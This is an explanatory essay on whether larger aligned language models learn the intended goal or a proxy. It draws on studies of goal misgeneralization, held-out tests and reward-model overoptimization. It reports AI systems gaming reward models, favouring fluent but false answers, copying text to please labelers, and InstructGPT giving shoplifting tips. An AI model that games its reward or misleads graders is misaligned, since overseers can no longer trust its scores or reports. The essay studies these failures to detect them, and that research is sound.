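# Telling whether larger models learn the intended goal or a better proxy

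## What a score that rises with model size leaves undecided

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model language and many facts, but the resulting model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as they intend. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train the model toward the kind of answer people preferred.

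Researchers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A scale trend is how a score changes as that number grows. Ideally the models differ only in size, but the larger model has often also been trained on more text or with more reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the change in score.

After alignment training, larger models often score better than smaller ones, even on tasks that weren't part of that training. The larger models may have learned more exactly what their developers wanted. But scores would also rise if they had learned something else that usually calls for the same answers, and had become better at that.

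### A summarizer that may only sound accurate

Suppose a company wants a model that writes accurate summaries of news articles. Nobody can write accuracy down as a formula, so the company roughly follows the method that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied to Reddit posts. People read a post with two candidate summaries and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these picks to give any summary a numerical score. It is trained so that the difference between two summaries' scores, passed through a logistic function, predicts the probability that people prefer the first. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the summarizer so that its summaries score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Of the two summarizers trained this way, the one with 6.7 billion parameters won more of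 its comparisons with human-written summaries than the one with 1.3 billion.

The intended goal is what the developers want the model to pursue, which in this example is to state only what the article supports. A proxy is a different target that agrees with the intended goal on most or all training examples. One proxy is sounding accurate, through smooth sentences, a confident tone and exact-looking dates. In most pairs of summaries, the same summary is better by either target, because a writer who takes care over the facts tends to take care over the prose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe alignment as a problem of mismatch, in which a model learns from a proxy that differs from what its developers really want, and they argue that more capable models can exploit subtler mismatches. They use "proxy" to mean the criterion that developers train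 on. Here it means any target that a model may have learned instead of the intended one, whether or not the training criterion was at fault.

A conflict item is a test input on which the intended goal and a named proxy lead to different answers. Suppose an article reports that a factory will reopen in May after a flood. One summary reads "factory flood, opening again May". The other is a polished sentence that says the factory will reopen in March. A model that has learned to choose accurate summaries will pick the first, while one that has learned to choose summaries that sound accurate will pick the second.

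*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a similar result from an earlier OpenAI project. The instructions asked labelers to choose useful and accurate summaries. A model trained on 60,000 of their judgments beat the human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. These scores did not reveal that the model was mostly copying, which the researchers found by examining its summaries. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Copying kept most of the summaries truthful (26 of 30 and 29 of 30, by the researchers' own check), but it was not what they had hoped to teach. One of their explanations was that labelers had mostly checked for copying, which is quick to do.

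### A wrong goal or a missing ability

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that fits the summarizer best, since it does not depend on reinforcement learning. In the paper's terms, a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of training on a few examples, is enough to make it do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, the behavior can be viewed as doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Saying that a model pursues a proxy in this sense describes its behavior, and does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to have any desire.

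According to Shah and colleagues, the earlier definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lacked the first condition and required only that the system act in a goal-directed way and fail to earn high reward. Without that condition, a capability failure can be mistaken for a wrong goal. A capability failure is a wrong answer that a model gives because it cannot do the task, whatever goal it pursues. A small summarizer that cannot check a date in a summary against the date in an article has little except the prose to judge by, so it picks the polished sentence about March. Its choice looks just like pursuit of the proxy. But the question is which summary the model would pick if it could check the date, and its choice gives no evidence about that.

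Shah and colleagues show both failures in one system, an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. During training a partner often led the way, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skillfully around the obstacles and kept following it, even though it could observe the repeated penalties it received.

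Increasing a model's scale ought to reduce capability failures but can make goal failures worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with a system that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions make the system less likely to blunder, but if the scoring part has a systematic bias, they can also lead the system more efficiently to the wrong outcome. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that it is often hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart in a given case.

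A summarizer can also end up with the proxy in more than one way. Labelers may fall for polished falsehoods, in which case the feedback rewards sounding accurate. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it goal misspecification. Or the labelers may never make a mistake, but polish and truth so rarely favor different summaries in the training pairs that the feedback fits both the intended goal and the proxy. Only this second case is goal misgeneralization. The report's example is an agent that learned to run to the place where a coin had always been. Better labels fix the first problem, and different training examples fix the second. For reading test scores, the distinction matters mainly if the labelers who fell for polish in training also grade the test, because their answer key then agrees with the proxy and the model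 loses no points for following it.

### Total scores and conflict items

A short calculation shows how little one can infer from a total score, even when the answer key is right. Suppose a test consists of binary items, such as "which of these two summaries is accurate?", and the answer key follows the intended goal. Let competence, *c*, be the chance that a model gives the answer its own target picks. Let *d* be the fraction of conflict items, those on which the intended goal and the proxy disagree.

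A goal-follower, a model whose target is the intended goal, scores *c*. For a proxy-follower there are two kinds of item to add up. On the fraction 1 − *d* the proxy picks the correct answer, and the model gives that answer with chance *c*. On the fraction *d* the proxy picks the wrong answer, so the model earns the mark only when it slips, with chance 1 − *c*. Its total score is

(1 − *d*)*c* + *d*(1 − *c*) = *c* − *d*(2*c* − 1).

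With *d* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.95, this comes to 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, the same total as a goal-follower with *c* = 0.905. The trend doesn't distinguish the two either. The proxy-follower's total rises by 1 − 2*d* = 0.9 for every unit of competence, while the goal-follower's rises by 1. Since nobody observes competence directly, a proxy-follower looks like a goal-follower that is improving slightly more slowly.

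On the conflict items alone, the goal-follower still scores *c*, and the proxy-follower scores 1 − *c*. As competence grows, the goal-follower's score rises and the proxy-follower's falls.

| Competence *c* | Goal-follower, all items | Proxy-follower, all items (*d* = 0.05) | Goal-follower, conflict items | Proxy-follower, conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
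| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.941 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In a test of 1,000 items, the two models that tie at 0.905 each get about 905 right. On the test's 50 conflict items, the goal-follower gets about 45 right and the proxy-follower two or three. The item-level results show this difference, but the average hides it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the same effect in self-driving cars, where a model that imitates human drivers slightly better on wide, easy roads can have the better average while handling rare hazards far worse. Their remedy is to give each requirement its own examples and pass mark, so that gains on one cannot offset failures on another.

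A high total score rules out some proxies. A model that follows a proxy can score at most 1 − *d*, even if it follows the proxy perfectly, where *d* is the share of test items on which the proxy and the goal disagree. A model that scores 0.97 is therefore not following a proxy that disagrees with the goal on 5% of the test, but it could still be following one that disagrees on 2%. Because *d* depends on the test items, a proxy that rarely conflicts with the goal on the test may conflict with it often in use.

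*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning. Its counterpart of a conflict item is a "distinguishing" situation, in which some behavior that is ideal for the proxy falls well short of the best result for the true goal. Suppose a behavior passes training if its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. If distinguishing situations make up no more than a fraction ε of training, then some behavior passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards, and does badly by the true goal wherever distinguishing situations are common. The theorem shows that such behavior is possible, but not how likely training is to produce it, which depends on what the learning process favors.

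### What real conflict items look like

Stiennon and colleagues ran several tests of this type on their reward models, although they did not use the name. The binary set-up suits a reward model because it scores two summaries and prefers one. On pairs where a person had edited a summary to improve it, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the improved version 81.2% of the time and the 6.7-billion one 83.7%, an ordinary improvement with scale. Results on the hand-built pairs changed much more. Given a post's title and the same title written out twice, the smaller model preferred the single title 84.6% of the time and the larger one 58.4%. Another test used posts from a section of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the reference summary, and the smaller model preferred the version without the question only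 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger one.

So between the same two sizes, one kind of error became much more common and another much rarer, while the average on the edited summaries barely changed. It isn't obvious which proxy explains the result for the repeated title. A growing bias toward longer text would explain it, but the larger model was slightly better at preferring improvements that made a summary shorter (66.0% against 63.6%). Two sizes are also very few for establishing a trend, and the table of these results has no error margins.

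### Assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation treats a model as equally competent on every item and for either target. That is probably false for the summarizer, because judging how a sentence sounds is easier than checking it against an article. Harder conflict items would lower a goal-follower's score toward 0.5, the level of guessing. A score far below 0.5 requires a systematic bias toward the wrong answer, but a wrong goal is only one possible cause. A model that checks facts badly may use polish as a clue to the truth, which would mislead it on every conflict item. This is why the capability condition of Shah and colleagues matters in practice. Before anyone reads a low conflict score as pursuit of the proxy, they need to show, with a clearer prompt or a little extra training, that the model can pick out the accurate summary on such items.

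The calculation also assumes that a model always follows the same target. If it follows the intended goal on a share *w* of the conflict items and the proxy on the rest, its score on those items is *wc* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*). At *w* = 0.5 the score is 0.5 at every level of competence, a flat line that looks like inability. For any *w* above 0.5, the score rises with competence. A rising score on conflict items therefore shows that the model follows the intended goal more often than the proxy, but it could still be following the proxy on 40% of them.

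The restriction to two answers is a smaller problem. With three or more, some of a proxy-follower's mistakes land on a third answer, so its conflict score drops below 1 − *c*. Errors in the answer key are more serious, because conflict items are by design the ones where a hurried person is most likely to mark the wrong answer as correct.

The last assumption is that the target stays the same as models grow. Larger models might instead move from a crude proxy to a better one that agrees with the intended goal on more inputs, but not all. Their scores would then rise on items designed to detect the crude proxy, much as they would if the models had learned the intended goal. We can't distinguish these cases using the two curves above, because that requires a calculation with more than one proxy.

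## Tests on tasks and labelers held out of training

A held-out task is one that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups found that alignment training improved models' performance on new kinds of tasks, and that larger models often gained more. Training should not have this effect if it teaches a model only the tasks it practiced, or a trick that happens to work on those tasks. The models are old (the largest, OpenAI's GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters and dates from 2020), but the researchers compared sizes within one family of models, so their results are fairly easy to read as scale trends.

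### Whole types of task held out

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested instruction tuning on a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one cluster, they trained a copy on the others. When they tested natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, they also removed the paraphrase datasets from training because the two tasks are so alike. The tuned model, FLAN, outscored GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw worked examples in the prompt.

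To measure the effect of size, Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters for testing and tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on other clusters. The two largest models improved substantially on the held-out tasks, while the three smaller ones got worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks may fill a small model's capacity, whereas a larger model has room left to learn to follow instructions.

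Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, got a different result for small models. They trained T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, after holding out every dataset belonging to four types of task. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size. Even a 3-billion-parameter version improved with the training, whereas FLAN's 8-billion version had got worse. The researchers suggest this might be because T0's base model had first learned to fill in missing words and its training prompts were more varied. FLAN's pattern therefore doesn't hold for all models, and the size at which held-out gains appear may depend on the pretraining and the prompts.

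Results like these rule out memorized answers, provided that the test data did not appear in pretraining. Both groups checked for this and found no sign that it had distorted their results. Webson and colleagues suspect that web text contains many common tasks in explicit form, such as lists of trivia questions with their answers, so a task missing from alignment training may still be familiar to the model. The results also rule out proxies that work on only one type of task. A model that had only learned to call a film review positive if it contains the word "great" would not improve at natural language inference.

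### Following an instruction or recognizing a task

The intended goal in these experiments is to follow the instruction. But a model could also recognize the type of text and give the usual kind of answer, making little use of the instruction. Wei and colleagues tested one version of this possibility by training two more models without instructions. One saw only inputs and outputs, and the other also saw the task and dataset names before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The first model saw instructions only at test time, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the gap. This is less of a concern for the second model, which the researchers tested with dataset names as well as with instructions.

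Webson and colleagues decline to say why prompts help. The leading explanation is that models learn to understand prompts as instructions, but the researchers note that Webson and Pavlick, in another 2021 paper, questioned how much a prompt's meaning matters. The relevant test is to give a model irrelevant or misleading instructions. A misleading instruction turns an ordinary question into a conflict item, because a model that follows instructions should change its answer and a model that only recognizes the task should not. If the score hardly drops, a good score after a correct instruction is weak evidence that the model was following it.

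On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, T0 scored 24 points lower with instructions than without them (a median of 33.65% versus 57.93%). A person would find the instructions redundant, since the unfinished passage makes the task plain. This doesn't mean that T0 ignores instructions, but on this task it was better at continuing text than at following instructions, and an average over tasks would hide that.

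The scoring method can favor a proxy too. On multiple-choice questions, Webson and colleagues counted as T0's answer whichever option it gave the highest probability. An option can be probable because it is correct, or because its wording is common. Short options also have an advantage, since every further word multiplies the probability by a number below one. New tasks leave this advantage in place if the researchers score them in the same way. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a measure that reduces the problem. They scored an answer *a* to a question *q* by

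log [*P*(*a* | *q*) / *P*(*a*)],

so that wording which is equally likely whatever the question earns nothing. The choice of measure made a significant difference to their results.

### A prompt that helped larger models more

Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, so the larger models had not seen more text. Their main intervention was a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They also trained models to respond without the prompt as they would have with it, a form of alignment training they call context distillation. It worked about as well as the prompt on many of their tests.

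None of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing to help with something harmful, so harmlessness was in effect held out. With the prompt, larger models tended to do better on harmlessness as well as on the qualities the conversations do show. The test was small, with about 50 pairs of answers per category, and the model had to pick the better answer in each pair. The researchers write that they did not try to separate alignment from capabilities, and larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt.

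Their measurements of toxic language are harder to explain by general ability. They had models continue 1,000 text openings and scored the results with an automated toxicity detector. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with model size when the prompt was included. On toxic openings, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models. If larger models were just better at everything, they should have produced less toxic text without the prompt too.

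Askell and colleagues explain that larger models are better at recognizing, from a few examples, what kind of text they are supposed to continue. On that account, larger models improve at imitating a well-behaved assistant. Askell and colleagues want a model to be honest about what it can do, and they worry that a prompt might produce only an honest-seeming imitation, such as an assistant that implies it can book a flight. Such an imitation would be a better proxy for honesty, departing from it mainly on questions about the model itself.

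Human ratings followed a less regular trend. Contractors talked to pairs of prompted models and chose the more helpful and honest response. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues don't believe the two largest models are equally capable. They attribute the similar ratings to the contractors' limited training and incentive to finish quickly.

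The same project also studied preference models (another name for reward models). For data with a ranked order of quality, such as summaries, learning from comparisons beat imitating good examples, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. For pass-or-fail data, such as whether code runs correctly, it made little difference. The researchers then trained preference models on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on reverted vandalism from Wikipedia before fine-tuning them on the target data. In large models, this greatly reduced the number of new examples needed, even when the new task was quite different, such as judging summaries. Evidently the websites' users and the people who judged summaries share something that large models can learn, which may be a sense of quality or a liking for the same surface features. We would expect transfer to succeed in either case.

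### New labelers, other languages and code

Preference training introduces another possible proxy, pleasing the particular people who supplied the comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained InstructGPT, an OpenAI series built on GPT-3, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using demonstrations and comparisons from about 40 contractors. They then hired new labelers who had supplied no training data. At every model size, the new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones.

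The researchers also tested the reward models by dividing the labelers into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. The training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a drop of under three points makes it unlikely that the reward models had mainly learned individual tastes. The test is much less able to detect tastes that labelers share, such as a liking for long, assured answers, and the held-out labelers came from the same two vendors as the training labelers.

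Ouyang and colleagues also trained all three model sizes against reward models of a single size, 6 billion parameters, so their comparison varies the model being trained but not the quality of the training signal. Models of every size could learn to satisfy any bias in the reward model, and a larger model may simply have been better at it.

Their evidence on languages and code is more interesting, though less systematic. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and instructions about code were very rare. InstructGPT could nevertheless summarize code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could perform these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting and usually didn't follow such instructions. Alignment training therefore seems to have changed how the model uses abilities it already had, even in areas that the training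 hardly covered. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can generalize the notion of following instructions. I think this is the best evidence of such generalization in their paper, but it rests on hand-picked examples and doesn't show how the effect changes with model size.

### The argument from variety

The strongest argument for held-out tests relies on training with many different tasks. Pursuing the intended goal works on every type of task, while few tricks do. Two experiments that kept model size fixed are consistent with this argument. Wei and colleagues increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, and average performance on held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis. Webson and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55, and the median score rose each time on all five held-out datasets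 they compared.

Shah and colleagues use a simple game to show the effect of variety in training. The agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. When it trained on 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, this agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples once no monsters were left. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

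As a rough calculation, suppose that a proxy fits the correct answers for any one type of task with probability *q*, independently of the other types. It then fits all of *k* types with probability *q* to the power *k*. Among crude proxies with *q* = 0.5, about 8 in 1,000 fit all of seven types, and about one in 2,000 fit all of eleven. Among better proxies with *q* = 0.95, about 698 in 1,000 fit all of seven types, and about 569 in 1,000 fit all of eleven. Testing on a held-out type of task adds one more trial, which exposes a surviving crude proxy half the time and a surviving better proxy one time in twenty.

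So variety is very effective against crude proxies but much less effective against better ones. The assumption of independence also fails for proxies that come from how people write or score answers. If the same labelers judge every task, a preference for length fits all the task types together, and adding more types doesn't help. The calculation doesn't predict which of the surviving targets a model will learn. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that a larger model has the capacity to learn something the tasks have in common. That could be the intended goal or any of the surviving proxies.

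A collection of many datasets can also cover a narrower range of tasks than it appears to. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and compared the results with InstructGPT on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for the classification and question answering that academic datasets favor. The comparison favored InstructGPT, which had trained on prompts from the same source, but it does show that success on held-out academic tasks did not fully carry over to ordinary requests.

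### Shortcuts that carry over to new people

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked directly for the kind of feature that a held-out test would miss. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same data, divided by user so that each person's judgments were in training for 20 runs and held out for the other 5. For every pair of responses, they could then compare how well the model predicted the person's choice when it had trained on that pair and when it had not. They did this on two datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (about 137,000 pairs), and asked which features of the responses explained the results.

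The strongest influence in PRISM was which of 21 language models had written each response. The reward models had learned to give higher scores to the style of certain language models, and on unseen pairs they did much worse when a person chose a response from one of the less popular ones. In Community Alignment, they did much worse on unseen judgments from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's English or choice of topics, but nearly all of its members had joined in a second round of recruitment. This is a reason for caution about InstructGPT's held-out labelers, because how well a reward model predicts new people's judgments may depend on whether they were recruited in the same way as the training labelers.

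The reward models tended to prefer responses that were longer, more complex, or did what the user asked. They relied on such features more for unseen pairs than for pairs they had trained on. They could memorize exceptions in the training pairs, such as a person who preferred a brief answer or a refusal, but fell back on the general rule for new pairs. A held-out score can therefore depend more on a shortcut than a training score does, and still be reasonably good if most people in the test also prefer the longer, more compliant answer. A small set of these features explained about half the variation in performance on unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment. Agreeing with the user contributed little overall.

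Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Performance on unseen pairs rose only slightly, and the same groups of features mattered. The comparison covers only two small models, and the researchers do not extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters. They also describe their findings as associations, since they did not intervene on the features. They recommend that future tests hold out whole groups of users, or all the responses written by a particular model. Such a test would at least break some of the correlations that an ordinary held-out set preserves.

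### InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting

The preference for compliance may have affected how InstructGPT answered harmful requests. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced more questions of the same sort, while InstructGPT at the same size replied with a paragraph of practical tips. Shah and colleagues conjecture that this was goal misgeneralization. If the training data contained few harmful requests, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted it as well as the intended goal of being informative only when that does no harm.

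Shah and colleagues also offer another explanation, that labelers may have preferred answers like the one about shoplifting, which would make this a case of specification gaming. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed, in correspondence with Shah and colleagues, that the rewards for such answers had been noisy, with labelers disagreeing about them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case remains unclear.

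The held-out results don't show whether a model learned the intended goal or a better proxy, because an informative answer to an ordinary request will please new labelers in either case. Telling the two apart would require checking how labelers ranked answers to harmful requests in the training data, and how many such requests there were.

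## Tests against a gold reward model

To tell whether training has improved a model or only raised its score, researchers would ideally have people compare its answers at every stage of training, but that takes a great many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true measure of quality, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and tracked the large model's scores while optimizing against one of the smaller models.

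### How the experiment works

Gao and colleagues call the large reward model the gold reward model. It has 6 billion parameters and comes from the InstructGPT project. The experiment had four steps.

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the one with the higher score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept a tenth of them for testing.
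3. They trained new reward models on the comparisons, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized a language model against one of these trained reward models and recorded both its trained score and its gold score.

They used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one that the trained reward model scores highest, without changing the language model itself.

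To measure how far optimization had moved the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(*y*) is the probability that the optimized model gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives it, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log (π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))],

where the average is over answers from the optimized model. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the optimized model favors answers that the starting model would rarely give. For best-of-*n* sampling it works out to log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 for *n* = 60,000.

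Gao and colleagues write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets how steeply the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the gold score falls while the trained score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from a theory, and the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up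 to *n* = 60,000.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

With the optimized model fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, larger trained reward models led to higher gold scores. The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every reward model and β shrank as the reward model grew, which makes the fitted gold score peak later and higher. A larger reward model was therefore a better proxy, because its scores agreed with the gold model's on more of the unusual answers that optimization produces. But all the fitted curves eventually turn down.

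The size of the model being optimized, usually called the policy, mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between trained and gold scores was almost the same for both. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Two policy sizes are too few to rule out that more capable policies exploit a reward model's mistakes sooner. The researchers warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

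### A second reward model trained on other comparisons

A few months earlier, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had used a similar check that started from human judgments. They split Anthropic's comparison data in half and trained separate preference models on each half. They then optimized policies against the models from one half (the "train" models) and scored them with the models from the other (the "test" models). Both the policies and the test models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter preference model in one set of runs, and against a preference model of its own size in another.

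In every case the two scores agreed early in training and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. Larger preference models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under the largest. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern.

The split detects mistakes that come from the particular comparisons in one half of the data. But the same crowdworkers supplied both halves, and Bai and colleagues caution that the two preference models may fail in the same places. One of their test items shows what this could look like. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other describes the Electoral College fluently but says a candidate needs 250 electors to win, when the correct number is 270. The researchers had marked the first answer as better, but their preference models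 strongly favored the second. If both preference models learn to favor confident detail, a policy can learn to produce it without the two scores diverging.

### Why the gold model is itself a proxy

The same problem arises with a gold reward model, and a small calculation shows how large it can be. Let *G* be how well an answer meets the intended goal. Let *S* be an error that the trained and gold reward models share, such as extra credit for sounding accurate. Such an error can begin with the people who labeled the gold model's training data, and the gold model's own labels then pass it on. Each reward model also has an error of its own, so that

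trained reward = *G* + *S* + *E*₁, and gold reward = *G* + *S* + *E*₂.

Suppose the four parts are independent and normally distributed across answers, each with mean zero. Let *G* have variance 1 and *S* and *E*₁ have variance 0.5 each. The trained reward then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41.

If we select answers whose trained reward is one standard deviation (1.41) above average, and the variables are normal, each part contributes to the 1.41 in proportion to its share of the variance. On average, *G* contributes half, or 0.71, and *S* and *E*₁ contribute a quarter each, or 0.35. *E*₂ stays at zero because the selection doesn't depend on it. The gold reward therefore rises by 0.71 + 0.35 = 1.06, but only the 0.71 from *G* is progress toward the goal. The other third of the rise comes from *S*, the shared error. Stronger selection makes the gold reward rise further, but a third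 of the rise is still shared error.

The trained reward overstates the improvement by 0.71. The experimenter sees a trained reward of 1.41 and a gold reward of 1.06, and so concludes that the overstatement is 0.35, about half its true size.

Shared error can also distort a scale trend. A small reward model might miss *S* altogether, because whatever fooled the labelers is too subtle for it to detect. A larger one might learn *S* along with the goal, and a still larger one might have no error of its own left. With the same variances, selecting answers one standard deviation up gives these gains:

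| Trained reward model | Trained reward | Gold reward | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* + *E*₁ (misses the shared error) | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| *G* + *S* + *E*₁ (learns the shared error) | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| *G* + *S* (no error of its own) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.82 |

Between the first row and the second, the gold reward rises by 30% while progress toward the goal falls by 13%. In the last row, the trained and gold rewards agree perfectly, so the largest reward model would appear to have learned the goal exactly, although a third of its gain is still shared error. The variances are invented, so the table shows only that this could happen.

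Gao and colleagues use a simpler version of this model, in which the trained reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. They point out that the gold score can never fall as the trained score rises under this model. It did fall in their experiments, so independent noise can't fully explain the results. Their main explanation is that optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout training, and the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Shared error could cause the same problem, and then progress toward the goal could reverse while the gold score was still rising. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their work.

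### What a synthetic standard can establish

A gold model is useful because it makes the divergence measurable and repeatable. It can score tens of thousands of answers at every stage of training, it gives the same answer the same score each time, and another laboratory can rerun the experiment. Within the experiment, it is also clear which reward model is wrong when the two disagree.

Tests against a gold reward model can establish how quickly optimization finds the mistakes a reward model made in learning from its labels, and how that depends on the reward model's size, the amount of data and the optimization method. Applying the results to human labels requires assuming that human preferences are about as hard to learn as the gold model's. These tests cannot establish that a policy with a rising gold score is improving by human standards, or that a larger policy with a higher gold score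 has learned the intended goal.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a stronger defense. It uses one judge to supply the reward and another as the gold standard, and measures how far their scores drift apart during training. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove this drift. That is correct if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score. But a bias toward a feature such as length has a growing effect as training makes that feature more common. If both judges have the bias, both scores rise together and no drift appears.

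### Later studies of size

Gao and colleagues' approach has held up reasonably well with newer models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Larger models would rely less on such features whether they had learned the intended goal or a better proxy.

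Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of comparison data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgments. They derive an upper limit on the gain for a simplified setting in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain grows roughly as

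√min(log *M*, *K*).

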